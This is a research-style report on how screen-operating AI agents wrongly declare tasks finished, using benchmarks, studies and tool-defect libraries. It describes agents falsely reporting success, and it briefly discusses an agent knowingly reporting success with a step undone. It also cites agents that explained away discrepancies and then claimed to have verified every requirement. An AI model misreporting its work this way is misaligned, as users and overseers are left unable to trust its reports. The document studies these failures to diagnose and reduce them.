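# How language-model agents mistake a visible screen element for a finished task, and how often

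## How a screen-operating agent decides it has finished

A GUI (graphical user interface) agent is a language-model system that does tasks by operating the windows, pages and buttons a person would use. A user might ask it to shorten the payment term on a company's invoices, and the agent clicks, types and scrolls through the accounting program until it judges that the work is complete. These agents have improved quickly on short tasks. On *OSWorld*, a benchmark of 369 tasks on a real desktop, the best model at the time succeeded on 12.24%, compared with 72.36% for people (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder successor from the XLANG Lab and collaborators, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a revised version of the old tasks but completed 20.6% of the new ones, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours.

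An agent can fail openly, by giving up or running out of steps. It can also stop and report success when the file has not been saved or the order has not been placed. A false completion is a run that the agent ends as finished although the required result is missing.

### The loop

An agent works in a cycle. The model receives an observation of the computer, reasons about what to do next and outputs an action. A surrounding program then carries out the action and returns a new observation. The record of the observations, stated reasoning and actions in one run is called a trajectory.

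Xie and colleagues model the cycle as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of acting on incomplete information. The state $s_t$ is everything the computer holds at step $t$, including files, databases and the memory of open programs. An action $a_t$ moves the computer to a new state $s_{t+1}$. The agent receives an observation $o_{t+1}$, which covers only part of that state, and chooses its next action from the instruction and the recent history. In the original experiments, that history was the three most recent observations and actions.

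An agent can observe the screen through screenshots, the accessibility tree, or both. The accessibility tree is a structured text description of the controls on the screen, which operating systems maintain for tools such as screen readers. On a web page, the DOM, the page's own structured description, serves much the same purpose. *DSAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of data-science work, has one setting with screenshots alone and one that adds the tree. *ProSoftArena* (2026), which covers professional software, also supplies the clipboard contents and the titles of open windows. *OSWorld 2.0* gives every model screenshots only.

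An accessibility tree can be more thorough than a screenshot for locating a button, but it is still a description of the interface. The raw trees in *OSWorld* also ran to millions of tokens (the units of text a model reads), so Xie and colleagues filtered the elements by visibility, among other criteria, and kept only each one's tag, name, text, position and size, which left roughly a text version of the screenshot.

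### The completion action

An agent stops by choosing an action from the same list that includes clicks and keystrokes. *OSWorld* adds three special actions to that list: WAIT, FAIL for a task the agent considers infeasible, and DONE for one it considers finished. The run ends when the agent issues DONE or FAIL, or when it reaches its limit on the number of actions. That limit was 15 in the first *OSWorld* experiments and 500 in the main runs of *OSWorld 2.0*.

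Commercial interfaces often have no explicit DONE signal. In the sample code of Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for screen control with the Claude models, the loop runs until the model replies without requesting another tool, and a comment at that point reads "No more tool use; task complete". In OpenAI's *Computer use*, the loop likewise repeats until the model stops returning computer calls. Google describes its loop as continuing until the task is complete, an error occurs or something terminates the process.

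Small differences in this code affect how easily a developer can tell why a run ended. Anthropic's sample function returns a list of messages whether the model stopped by itself or hit the limit of ten rounds, so the calling program has to inspect the messages to tell which happened. A newer sample from OpenAI raises an error at its limit of twenty responses, with an instruction to inspect the last result. When the model stops by itself, both loops end without opening a file or querying a database to check that the task is done.

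Benchmarks check the agent's work only after it has finished. *OSWorld* retrieves files, cookies or settings from the machine and runs a checker, a script written for that one task. The checker tests the underlying state, meaning what the file, database or server actually holds. The agent does not see the checker during the run. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a study of command-line agents and the programs that run them, found that the checker was hidden from the agent in every configuration it examined. The agent had to invent its own acceptance criterion, and its final check relied on evidence it had produced itself.

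In the basic loop, nothing checks the model's decision that it has finished, but a developer can add an outside test. OpenAI's documentation includes a small program in which a model types a name into a visitor-badge form and clicks a button. Ordinary code then reads the page and raises an error unless the badge text is right. This works because the toy page has no server behind it, so the text on the page is the only state to check. Some newer designs, including *StructAgent* (2026), treat the completion action as a proposal that a separate component may reject.

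### The Save form

Suppose the accounting program runs in a browser. The payment term field on its settings page contains 30 days, and the user has asked the agent to change it to 14. The agent clears the field and types 14, and the next screenshot shows the new value. But the agent has not pressed Save, so the database on the server still holds 30, and the next invoice will give the customer 30 days to pay.

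Save is the commit step, the action that makes the changes take effect, and everything before it worked. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry out digital work, separates four easily confused stages: the agent attempts an action, the interface accepts the call, the effect reaches the target state (committed), and a check against the requirement confirms it (verified). The typing in the Save form has reached the second stage. Anthropic's documentation allows the surrounding program to answer a click or a keystroke with a plain "OK", which means only that the input went through. The screenshot then looks exactly as it would if the changes had been saved.

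Screen-operating agents sometimes declare success without checking the result. *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of early stopping in which an agent toggles a setting and declares success without verifying that the state changed. The paper attributes this to leaving completion to the model's implicit judgment. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), which compares agents working through screens with agents working through commands, describes runs in which the agent carries out a plausible sequence of interface steps, then immediately declares success without checking the exported file or the saved state.

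Checking each step does not necessarily help. Anthropic warns that Claude "sometimes acts as if its actions succeeded" and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after every step and evaluate the outcome. In the Save form, an agent could follow that advice by typing 14, seeing 14 in the screenshot, and correctly concluding that the step succeeded. It could still fail to click Save, because the check covers only the steps it has taken.

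Reading screenshots more accurately does not always prevent this error. Suppose a second accounting program has a settings page that stores every change as soon as it appears in the field, with no Save button. Both programs' pages are long enough that the bottom lies below the visible area, so the screenshots are identical. In the formal model, an agent with the same instruction, history and screenshot has the same probability $p$ of issuing its completion action in either program. It therefore stops wrongly with probability $p$ in the first program and continues needlessly with probability $1-p$ in the second, so lowering one error raises the other. Knowledge of how such software usually behaves can lead to a better $p$, but to tell the two cases apart the agent needs another action, such as scrolling down or reopening the page, that makes the observations differ.

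### What the screen leaves out

Even after the agent presses Save, the screen may not match the application's state. If the server takes two seconds to respond, a screenshot taken after half a second shows the page before the update is complete. Han and colleagues note that interface changes can lag behind actions, so an immediate screenshot can leave the outcome unclear. One use of the WAIT action is to allow for this delay, and *OSWorld 2.0* inserts a three-second pause after every action.

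The screen can also change before the agent clicks, because the model takes time to choose an action. In one *OSWorld 2.0* booking task, a promotional pop-up drifts across the page, and the agent tries to close it but clicks where the close button used to be. A click on Save can miss in the same way if the page shifts, and the field will still show 14. Batching widens the gap between what the model last saw and what is on the screen. Anthropic's tool lets the model send a click, some typing and another click together, and unless the batch ends with a screenshot or the surrounding program adds one, the model plans its next move without having seen the result.

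Other evidence is on the computer but outside the screenshot. The Save button and a line of red text giving the program's minimum term of 15 days may both be below the visible part of the page. Some evidence is in the screenshot but too small to read. Anthropic lists tab titles, status-bar text and button labels among the items that may be illegible at a screenshot's default resolution, and provides a zoom action for them. Many desktop programs mark unsaved changes in places like these.

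The screen may also show no trace of the state that determines whether a task is complete. Xu and colleagues cite a messaging task from AndroidWorld, a benchmark on phones, which counts as complete only if the intended message is in the phone's SMS database, regardless of what the conversation on the screen shows. *OSWorld 2.0* changes some tasks while the agent is working. In a purchase-order task, a team-chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and vendor constraints, but the order form the agent has already filled in looks as complete as before. Han and colleagues, whose own system checks completion largely by what is visible, acknowledge that a screen can look right when file contents are wrong or writes are still pending.

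Reading the state directly can also give a wrong answer, for example when a script opens an outdated copy of a file. In *StructAgent*, probes of files and applications found evidence that screenshots had missed, but screenshots also revealed that some probes had matched stale data or a stand-in for the real result.

### Four outcomes

The person who asked for the payment-term run cares about what the database holds at the end and whether the agent declared the run finished. These two facts give four cases.

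| | The agent ends the run as finished | The agent does not |
|---|---|---|
| The database holds 14 | Finished and said so | Finished but did not stop |
| The database still holds 30 | Not finished but said so | Not finished and did not say so |

A successful run is weak evidence that the agent's decision to stop was a good one. An agent that types the required value, presses Save and then stops has completed the task. An agent that stops without pressing Save also completes it if the program saves changes automatically, but the same actions fail in a program that doesn't.

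In a false completion, the agent says it has finished when it has not. A rule in *OS-Themis* (2026), a system that uses models to judge GUI trajectories, fits this case well. If every verified step before the end appears sound but the goal is still unmet, the judge should attribute the failure to the termination step. In the Save form, one more click would have completed the task.

The lower right-hand box contains more than one kind of outcome. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), a benchmark for GUI agents that work in parallel, divides its failed runs into "silent miscompletions" and "honest terminations", and the second group includes both agents that called a fail function and agents that exhausted their budget. The user learns from a fail call that the payment term has not changed, but has to discover this themselves if the budget runs out. Giving up can also be correct. *OSWorld*,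 for example, includes 30 infeasible tasks and gives credit for recognising them. Premature termination means stopping for any reason before all required steps are done, so it includes both false completion and giving up on a task the agent could have completed.

An agent can also complete a task and keep going, which is the opposite of the Save error. For example, it presses Ctrl+S and the program saves, but nothing on the screen changes. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), a study of how GUI agents recover from their own mistakes, instructs its judging model to allow for shortcuts like this that work without visual feedback. An agent that keeps looking for confirmation may repeat the action. Saving twice is harmless, but the agent could also place a duplicate order or click a switch again and reverse the setting. A checker that reads only the final state will pass such a run if the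 right value is still there, so the success rate may not reveal the error.

A successful score on *OSWorld* may not mean that the agent saved its work. Before the checkers run, *OSWorld* does some post-processing, which on some tasks includes saving files so that the script can retrieve them. On such a task, the software may save a file that the agent left unsaved, and a run that would have failed its user can score as a success.

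### An honest mistake or a false report

The database holds 30 and the agent reported success, so the agent was wrong, but these facts don't show why. The agent may have taken the visible 14 as proof that the task was complete. In that case the 14 was a false completion signal, meaning something on the screen that the agent takes as proof of completion when the task is not complete. The agent may also have tried to click Save, missed, and not checked. It may have lost track of the instruction halfway through a longer job. Or it may have noticed that Save was still unpressed and reported success anyway. A checker gives the same result in all four cases. Telling them apart requires the trajectory, and even the reasoning the agent states there is an imperfect guide to what produced the action.

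Only the first of these is clearly a case of an agent being misled by the screen. In the last, the agent knowingly makes a false report, which needs a different remedy because clearer evidence does little for an agent that already has the facts. This report is about honest mistakes in reading the screen.

An agent can mistakenly report success even when the images it receives show that the task failed. *RUIBench* (2026), which studies language-model agents that control robots, gave a fresh model only the final camera frames that the original agent had already received. Across 23 tasks, the fresh model recognised 70.2% of the false success claims by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 80.9% of those by Codex, OpenAI's. The original agents therefore usually had evidence of failure but did not act on it. The proportions may differ for office software, but the result suggests that misleading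 screens do not explain every false completion.

Some cases are hard to classify. *Finding the Right Fit* examined 45 failed command-line tasks for one agent. In three of them, the agent noticed a discrepancy during its own checks, attributed it to a cause outside the work it was delivering, such as a fault in its own test code, and stopped. It then reported that it had verified every requirement, but each time the grader failed the item the agent had dismissed. If the agent believed its own explanation, this was a mistake, though a less excusable one than overlooking a button, and the agent still claimed more in its report than its checks supported. *OSWorld 2.0* describes related behavior in GUI agents, which sometimes notice a problem and submit without changing the plan. Counts of false completions generally include such runs along with simple misreadings.

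## What agents mistake for a finished task

In the Save form, the agent could take the 14 in the payment-term field as proof that the task was done. Other tasks produce other false signs of completion, and most published cases fit one of five kinds. Each kind describes what the agent could see when it stopped, so one run can fit two kinds.

| What the agent has in view | What is missing | What the trajectory shows |
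|---|---|---|
| The right page or form | The work on that page | Navigation, then the completion action, with fields still empty |
| The right option, selected | The commit step | A choice in a menu or dialog, with no Save, Send or OK after it |
| Roughly the requested value, or the right value in only some places | The exact value, or the remaining places | A requirement in the instruction that no action addresses |
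| A success message | Any change in the underlying state | A commit step and a message, with no later look at the record |
| The end of a plausible sequence of steps | The output, or any look at it | Export or save steps, then the completion action straight away |

A match in the last column is a reason to check the underlying state. It doesn't establish that the agent misread the screen, because an agent that forgot a requirement can take the same actions.

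### Arriving at the right page

In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) ran agents on live websites. One task was to track a customer's rebate at Menards, an American hardware chain, and the instruction included the customer's name, house number and zip code. The agent reached the "Track Your Rebate" page and stopped without filling in the form. In its closing reasoning, the agent noted that the form was ready for the customer's information and called the task finished because "the user has been guided to the correct section for submission".

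The agent correctly described the form as waiting for input, so a sharper screenshot would not have helped. Its error was to change the task from tracking a rebate to showing someone where to track it. A reviewer could catch this without seeing the page, because the agent never typed the house number and zip code given in the instruction.

An agent can also mistake a related page for the right one. One agent was asked to check the rating and user reviews of the game *Deathloop* on the site IGN, and it followed a search result and ended up on IGN's own review article. Pan and colleagues classify this as a failure to reverse a wrong turn, but do not say whether the agent declared success.

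*WebCanvas* scores agents on "key nodes", milestones that every route to the goal has to pass, such as opening a certain page or applying a filter. Annotators found that reaching the last milestone was enough to establish completion in only 46 of the 104 test tasks. In the other 58, an agent could reach it and still have skipped something the task required. The last page of a run is therefore weak evidence of completion for a human reviewer too.

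One of the benchmark's metrics scored agents higher for wrongly declaring a task finished than for running out of steps. An agent that had passed three of five milestones received 0.6 if it declared the task finished, but 0.48 if it reached the step limit.

### Selecting without committing

*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents carried out everyday desktop commands collected from blind computer users. One command in Microsoft Word was "Save this file as a PDF". The agent found the export option and selected PDF but did not click the final Save button, so Word never produced the file.

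An agent could mistake a selection for a completed action because some selections take effect immediately. In Word, choosing Arial from the font list changes the selected text at once, but choosing PDF in the export dialog only sets the format that will be used when someone presses Save. An agent that has just made several formatting changes has seen selection work every time, and nothing about the highlighted PDF option shows that it still has to press Save.

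The case is an anecdote, though, and Kodandaram and colleagues do not say whether the agent then issued its completion action, which is the most important fact for judging a false completion. The agent could instead have kept repeating an action or carried on without making progress, two other endings they discuss. They document only a missing commit step at the end of an otherwise correct path.

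### Close, or right in only one place

Many instructions contain several requirements, and the task is complete only if all of them hold. For "change the font to Arial and the font size to 14", the requirement is

$$\text{font} = \text{Arial} \;\land\; \text{size} = 14.$$

Agents in the same study sometimes changed the font but not the size, or inserted a page number in a footer without keeping it centred. After either error, the screen shows a real and relevant change, so an agent checking whether the edit worked can accurately report that it did.

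In other cases the agent accepts the closest value that is easy to select. When a user asked for a 15 by 15 table in Word, agents stopped at the edge of the table menu's small grid instead of opening the dialog for larger tables. Asked for custom margins, they sometimes picked the Normal or Narrow preset. An agent can also put a correct value in the wrong place. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent entering a formula in a spreadsheet's Total Hours column when it belonged under Total Earned.

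None of these examples includes a statement that the agent declared success. In separate work on how hard it is to set a control exactly, *FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 2,257 still screenshots from phones, websites and desktop programs. Each screenshot came with an instruction to set a slider, switch, date picker or similar control to a stated value. An answer counted only if the model's first action landed on the control and would produce exactly that value.

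Models often found the right control without setting it correctly. UGround-7B, the best model on average, found the control in 53.0% of the tasks but achieved the required value in 22.8%. Its highest rate for achieving the value on any platform was 32.8%, on websites. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the control in 36.4% of the tasks on average and achieved the value in 10.0%.

The models failed partly because they aimed at the wrong place. When a helper model supplied the target's coordinates, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose by an average of 14.9 percentage points. The coordinates removed 85% of the errors that came from confusing one location with another, but only 45% of those that came from misreading the control's state. An agent that can't reliably tell whether a slider is at 50 or 53 will have the same difficulty when it checks its own work. But the models are older, each test allowed only one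 action, and Ji and colleagues never asked a model whether it had finished. An agent in a live program could look again and adjust the slider.

### A success message with nothing behind it

Suppose the agent changes a term from 30 days to 14 in the accounting program and presses Save. A green banner reads "Settings saved", but the program displays that banner as soon as the browser sends the request. The server then rejects the change because the minimum term is 15 days, and the database keeps the old value. The agent has pressed the right button and read the screen correctly, but the banner is wrong. Reopening the settings page would show that the term is still 30 days.

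The screen misleads the agent more clearly in this kind of mistake than in the other four, but there is little evidence of it from ordinary software. Choi and colleagues sorted GUI agents' failures into four broad categories. The examples in one category include "assuming a failed action succeeded", and those in another include wrongly inferring that a form, filter or sort order has changed. They don't count either example separately or describe a run in which a false message led the agent to stop. There is better-controlled evidence on related problems, such as software tools that return success after a failure and forged success messages planted on websites.

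A visible change on the screen can mislead an agent even when no message appears. In another of their examples, an agent that should have created a bookmarks folder pressed Ctrl+Shift+B, which shows or hides the bookmarks bar. That keystroke changes the screen, so a check for any change would pass, and the agent therefore has to know which change to expect.

### A finished procedure and an unopened output

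Sometimes an agent works through a sensible series of steps and stops at the end, and no single screen element stands out as the signal it mistook for completion. *GUI vs. CLI* documents a case in the audio editor Audacity. The task was to add three labels to a 12-second recording, save the project, and export the labels to a text file. The agent put all three labels at the right times, interacted with an export dialog, and issued DONE, but the text file did not exist. The agent could have checked for the file in a file manager but did not.

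This run is a confirmed false completion, since both the completion action and the missing file are on record. The cause is less certain. The agent may have taken the dialog's closing as proof that the file had been exported, or it may have marked the last step on its list as done without checking the screen.

The study tested screen-operating and command-line agents on the same 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, with identical goals, starting states and checkers. The screen agents could only click, drag, scroll and type. The best screen agent, using GPT-5.4, passed every check on 59.1% of the tasks, and the best command-line agent, using GPT-5.5, did so on 48.2%.

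The researchers then read 80 randomly chosen failures of the GPT-5.4 screen agent and gave each one primary cause. They attributed 61.3% to errors in carrying out a workflow, such as skipping confirmations, doing steps in the wrong order or stopping early, and 38.7% to failures to find the right control. When a run ended without a final check, as the Audacity run did, they classified it under whichever of these two causes accompanied the missing check. The study therefore supports the claim that missing final checks recur, but doesn't measure how often.

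A follow-up experiment tested whether agents fail because they don't know the procedure. For 176 tasks, the researchers rewrote the instructions to spell out the menu paths, dialog confirmations and save or export steps. The pass rate rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, a net gain of one task, although the average run became about a fifth shorter. Knowing about a Save step evidently doesn't ensure that an agent carries it out successfully. The rewritten instructions did not ask the agent to open the output afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how much a final check would have helped.

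Checking stored data doesn't reveal a mistake if the agent checks the wrong place. In the same study, a command-line agent had to change Audacity's default sample format. It changed a setting with a plausible name instead of the one that controlled the default. If the agent had read back the setting it edited, it would have found the value it wrote.

### Can models tell what changed?

An agent that checks its work by comparing screenshots has to recognise what its last action did. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tested this ability directly, using recordings of people doing office work on Linux desktops. It divides a computer's state into what the interface shows, hidden application state such as unsaved edits, and the contents of files. A saved and an unsaved document may differ on screen by one character in the title bar.

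The benchmark has two tests. The first has 1,550 pairs of frames, one from just before an action and one from about a second after it, and the model has to say what the action was. The models did well on clicks, with a best F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines how many cases a model finds with how often it is right, and 1 is perfect). They did much worse on key commands such as Ctrl+S, where the best F1 was 0.66 and the best model named the exact keys in 46.4% of cases.

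Even these numbers probably overstate how well the models do on saves. Human reviewers discarded every pair in which the two frames did not clearly identify a single action, over 40% of the candidates. This rule would be especially likely to remove saves that change nothing visible.

In the second test, models have to put three screenshots taken seconds or minutes apart in order, such as a document that is empty, then edited, then saved and closed. In 105 of the 463 sets, one screenshot is an intruder from a different recording, which the model has to reject without being told it might be there. Gemini 3.6 Flash was the most accurate, with correct answers on 65.1% of the ordinary sets and 65.7% of those with an intruder. Random answers would score about 8%. In its best configuration for spotting intruders, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 97.1% of them, but it also ordered the other two screenshots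 correctly in only 51.4% of cases. Telling the models the user's goal made them better at spotting intruders and slightly worse at ordering the ordinary sets.

Pillai and colleagues report that Gemini 3.6 Flash had scored 83% on *OSWorld*, so a model can complete most short desktop tasks and still misjudge the order of events on a screen about a third of the time. These figures are compatible because an agent in a live run knows which actions it took and in what order, while the event-order benchmark doesn't include that history. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model can tell that a task is complete. It shows a weakness that could cause false completions but doesn't measure how many it causes.

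More screenshots do not necessarily make the relevant change easier to find. Choi and colleagues gave an agent based on GPT-5.4-mini full screenshots from earlier successful runs as examples. Misreadings of the screen fell slightly, from 73.1% to 69.6% of labelled *OSWorld* runs, but clicks that missed their target rose from 27.5% to 36.1%. Images cropped to the region where an action had taken effect cut misreadings by 37.3 percentage points. A judging model assigned all these labels, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. The direction of the results is consistent with the saved-document problem, in which the one informative character occupies a tiny part of the screen.

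### The reasoning behind an early stop

Misperception cannot explain the rebate case, because the agent saw the empty form and stopped anyway. Pan and colleagues offered three explanations for why agents stop this way, based on reading failed runs, but did not count how often each applied. The agents were also weak by current standards, and the best completed 23.1% of the test tasks.

One explanation is that the agent drops part of the task, so that "reach this page and fill in the form" becomes "reach this page". Work from 2026 confirms that agents still drop parts of an instruction, as with the missing font size and the preset margins. How often this leads to a false completion is unknown. Choi and colleagues group misunderstood success conditions, early termination and solving a different task as cognitive failure, which their judging model found in 82.6% of the *OSWorld* runs it labelled.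 That category also includes ordinary planning mistakes, so the figure is at most an upper bound.

Another explanation is that the agent mistakes its own earlier intention for a completed action. The history given to a *WebCanvas* agent contained its past thoughts as well as its past actions. If the agent writes that it will now submit the form and then produces a faulty click, the stated intention stays in the history, and a few steps later the agent takes it as a record that the form was submitted. The sign of this in a trajectory is a stated plan to commit with no successful commit action after it.

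Recent sources report the outcome this account predicts. Choi and colleagues list it as a type of failure, and Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes behaves as if its actions had succeeded. Neither shows that the agent's earlier reasoning caused it. A proper test would delete the stated reasoning from the history, leave everything else unchanged, and count false completions.

*WebCanvas* reports a similar experiment, which switched off the step-by-step reasoning format but kept the agent's memory of past steps. Task success rose from 16.5% to 22.1% with GPT-3.5 and from 17.3% to 19.2% with the open model Mixtral, but fell from 23.1% to 22.1% with GPT-4. The result is compatible with the explanation for the weakest model but is hardly evidence for it, because removing the reasoning also changes how a model chooses every action, and the experiment measured task success, not how often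 agents stopped early.

They also let a second model call decide when the task was complete. On a sample of 130 tasks, using GPT-4 in both roles lowered success from 16.9% to 13.8%, which the researchers attributed partly to overconfidence about completion. The judging call received the same history as the agent, including the agent's written reasoning, so it could repeat the agent's error about whether an action had gone through. In *RUIBench*, by contrast, a fresh model that was given only the final camera frames caught most of the false success claims. The two set-ups differ too much for a clean comparison, but the results suggest withholding the agent's account of its work from the checker.

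The remaining explanation is that an agent lowers its standard for success when it gets stuck. The rebate agent's closing reasoning fits this explanation as well as the idea that the agent shrank the task, since the agent mentions "overcoming challenges related to the website's interaction model" just before it redefines success. The agent in the 15-by-15 table case similarly settled for what the visible grid allowed. The closest recent parallel is in *Finding the Right Fit*, where command-line agents noticed a discrepancy, explained it away and reported success.

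This evidence all comes from individual cases. No one in these studies made the last step harder while keeping the rest of the task the same, which would be necessary to show that difficulty lowers the agent's standard for calling a task finished. Difficulty can also lead an agent to report that a task can't be done. In one of the custom-margin runs in Word, the agent failed to find the setting and reported that no such option existed. That report was also false, but the user could at least tell from it that the margins had not changed.

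## When the agent's own tools report success too early

The explanations for the rebate case all place the error in the model's reasoning. A false signal can also arise earlier, in the software between the model and the screen, whose parts developers call tools. Some tools capture the screen or the page's structure, and others carry out the model's clicks and keystrokes and report what happened. In the Save form, a click tool might return "success" even though the click missed the Save button, and the model would then reason from a false report.

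### What a success report covers

Tools usually report whether they performed an action and leave the model to judge whether the task is done. The documentation of Stagehand, a browser-automation library, gives a sample reply to a scroll command in which "success" is true and the message begins "Action [scrollTo] performed successfully". *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), which describes the agent software openJiuwen, states that the software's success mark records only that it carried out the action as asked. The model has to judge whether the action had the intended effect. To help, the tool attaches a new screenshot taken 0.8 seconds after the action.

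Models are more likely to question a tool that returns an error than one that returns a wrong answer in the usual format. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted faults in the tools that six models used for 24 multi-step tasks, such as managing files and booking travel. The models called functions directly and had no screen. They treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60%. They also did so in 26.8% of trials without a planted fault, so the error raised the rate by 64.5 percentage points and the wrong value raised it by 32. Instructing the models to check each tool result did not improve detection.

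A false "success" also has the format the agent expects. It may be harder to catch than a wrong number, which can look odd beside other numbers, because the word "success" is the same in good and bad runs. The experiment didn't test this directly, and the models it used, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are behind the current best.

### The MALVA defect library

*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on faulty tools in GUI agents. The researchers built MALVA, a library of confirmed defects from 40 open-source applications as they stood on 1 January 2026. Of these applications, 16 operate websites, 17 desktops and 7 phones.

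The researchers started with about 2,000 issue reports, in which users and developers describe bugs. They narrowed these to 208 candidates using keyword filters, a language model and manual review. Half were closed issues, for which the researchers could study the developers' discussions and fixes. For the open issues, they wrote 62 tasks and ran each one 20 times. They confirmed 99 defects in all, then looked for each mistake in the other 39 applications. With the further cases they could reproduce, the total came to 335, which they sorted into 11 patterns.

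| Stage | Pattern | What the software fails to do | Applications affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Observation hallucination | Check that a claimed result or target exists | 33% |
| Observation | Target grounding error | Match the intended target to the right element or position | 38% |
| Observation | State exposure gap | Pass on hidden facts, such as which window is on top | 18% |
| Planning | Progress check failure | Notice that repeated steps change nothing | 65% |
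| Planning | Escalation boundary failure | Stop at a CAPTCHA or similar barrier | 5% |
| Planning | Context budget overflow | Keep the model's input within its size limit | 48% |
| Execution | Tool schema mismatch | Parse the action the model wrote | 63% |
| Execution | Parameter semantics error | Keep the meaning of the action's values | 25% |
| Execution | Missing execution preconditions | Check that the target is ready for the action | 33% |
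| Feedback | Temporal feedback mismatch | Wait for an action's effect before reporting it | 20% |
| Feedback | Lifecycle propagation failure | Report that a session or window has crashed or closed | 58% |

Incorrect behavior appeared in 86.6% of the failures, and in 119 of the 335 there was no stop or error to alert the user. Not all 119 are false completions, because an agent that clicks the wrong item and carries on also behaves incorrectly without stopping.

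The percentages count applications with a defect, not runs that fail. An application counts as affected even if its defect spoils only an unusual run. The researchers used 1,240 task runs to confirm defects, but did not estimate a failure rate. The total of 335 also depends on their search, since a mistake that is easy to recognise in other programs will yield more cases. Silent failures are probably under-represented among the original reports, because users report what they notice. Most of the applications were also less than a year old, and commercial agents may have different faults.

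### Completion accepted without evidence

A user gave gemini-browser, a web agent, a task that involved saving a file. The application reported the task done without having written the file, and nothing in the software checked for the file before accepting the task as complete. In another application, a browser agent reported changing a switch on a page when the switch was still in its old position.

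Shao and colleagues classify both cases as observation hallucination, which they found in 13 applications, with an average of 2.69 cases in each. The category also includes actions on targets that don't exist. For example, AppAgent, a phone agent, tried to tap element 70 on a screen where it had detected 66 elements, which raised an error that is hard to mistake for success. The researchers don't count the two kinds separately, so they found completion accepted without evidence in at most 33% of the applications they studied.

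It is debatable whether the gemini-browser case is a fault in the tools. If the model's output said the file was saved, the software only passed that message on, as the basic agent loop is designed to do. Shao and colleagues treat the missing check as the defect, since the software could have looked for the file regardless of the model's output. On that view, a model's mistake and a program's failure to check for it can together cause a false completion.

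### Actions that never reach their target

In another case from the study, a user asked UI-TARS-desktop, an open-source desktop agent, to send a greeting through WhatsApp. The agent minimised its main window but left a small, transparent status window on top of the desktop. It typed the greeting successfully because nothing covered the text field. The model then chose the coordinates of the Send button, and the tool clicked there. But the status window covered the button, so the operating system sent the click to that window, and WhatsApp never sent the message.

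The model picked the right button, but the screenshot tool's output gave only the button's position and didn't show that another window would receive the click. A tool that checks only whether it clicked at the requested coordinates would report success here. The failure might still have been visible on the screen, because an unsent greeting stays in the text field and doesn't appear in the conversation. Shao and colleagues don't describe how the run ended, so the case shows that the click meant to send the greeting was lost, but not that the agent wrongly treated the task as finished.

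An action can also go wrong before it reaches any window. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) built a test application that records the input it receives. When they sent input over a remote connection using PyAutoGUI, a common library for controlling the mouse and keyboard, 11 of 94 supported tests failed. For example, "<" arrived as ">", and accented letters disappeared. They also found an agent program for the model Qwen3.5 that carried out the first action in a reply and silently discarded the rest.

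If an agent answered "type 14, then click Save", that program would drop the Save click. The click would still appear in the agent's history if the history kept the full reply. Faulty software could therefore cause the confusion between intended and completed actions suggested in *WebCanvas*, even if the model reasoned correctly. A reviewer who read only the model's output would also think the agent had clicked Save.

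### Success reported before the screen has updated

Some tools report success correctly but too soon. In cua, an open-source system for running desktop agents, the tool sends a keystroke and returns success as soon as the system acknowledges it. The screen hasn't finished redrawing by then, so the next screenshot still shows the state before the keystroke. Shao and colleagues found this pattern in eight applications, averaging 1.38 cases each, or about 11 of the 335 defects.

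The browser agent Skyvern had a similar fault. One of its helper functions calls "page.act", which performs an action described in ordinary language, and then returns a result marked "completed=True" without checking the page again. According to Skyvern's documentation, "page.act" returns no value, so the mark can mean little more than that the call ended without an error. A separate function, "page.validate", checks whether the page meets a stated condition and returns true or false. Shao and colleagues confirmed the fault as a defect but don't describe a task that failed because of it.

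Whether an early screenshot leads to a false completion depends on what the screen would have shown after it updated. Aggarwal and colleagues cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from more than two seconds to under 30 milliseconds. In one run, the agent opened a Save As dialog but received a screenshot without it. Because the missing dialog looked like a failure, the agent requested another screenshot 5.8 seconds later, which showed the dialog.

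In the Save form, the late update could instead be the server's rejection of the 14-day term. A screenshot taken too early would then look just like a successful save, and the agent might stop before the rejection appears. An agent can make the same mistake if a brief error message appears and vanishes between two screenshots. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, call this a "missed" event and distinguish it from a "stale" decision, in which the agent uses an old observation when a newer one is available. They tested whether agents respond in time to moving balloons and expiring codes, but not whether agents stop too early.

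Agents fairly often take a screenshot before the screen has finished updating. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) found that *OSWorld*'s official agent scripts wait from 0 to 10 seconds after an action. In their own runs, the screen took a median of 1.22 seconds to settle, but 1% of the time it took more than about 15.8 seconds. If openJiuwen's screens settled at the same speed, its 0.8-second delay would be too short for more than half of all actions.

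With fixed waits, one agent acted on a screenshot of a still-changing screen in 9.6% of steps and another in 11.4%. For both agents, the screen changed between the screenshot and the action in about 17% of steps. These figures include changes anywhere on the screen. The part the agent was aiming at changed in only about 1% of targeted actions.

In these experiments, timing had little effect on how many tasks the agents completed. A small monitoring model that waited for the screen to settle lowered the 9.6% to 2.6%, while task success went from 66.3% to 68.0%, less than the variation between repeated runs. When Aggarwal and colleagues took screenshots much faster, the premature ones mostly added steps. The agent needed 8.2 rounds of actions per task instead of 5.9, but its *OSWorld* score was almost unchanged, at 90.4% compared with 90.8%.

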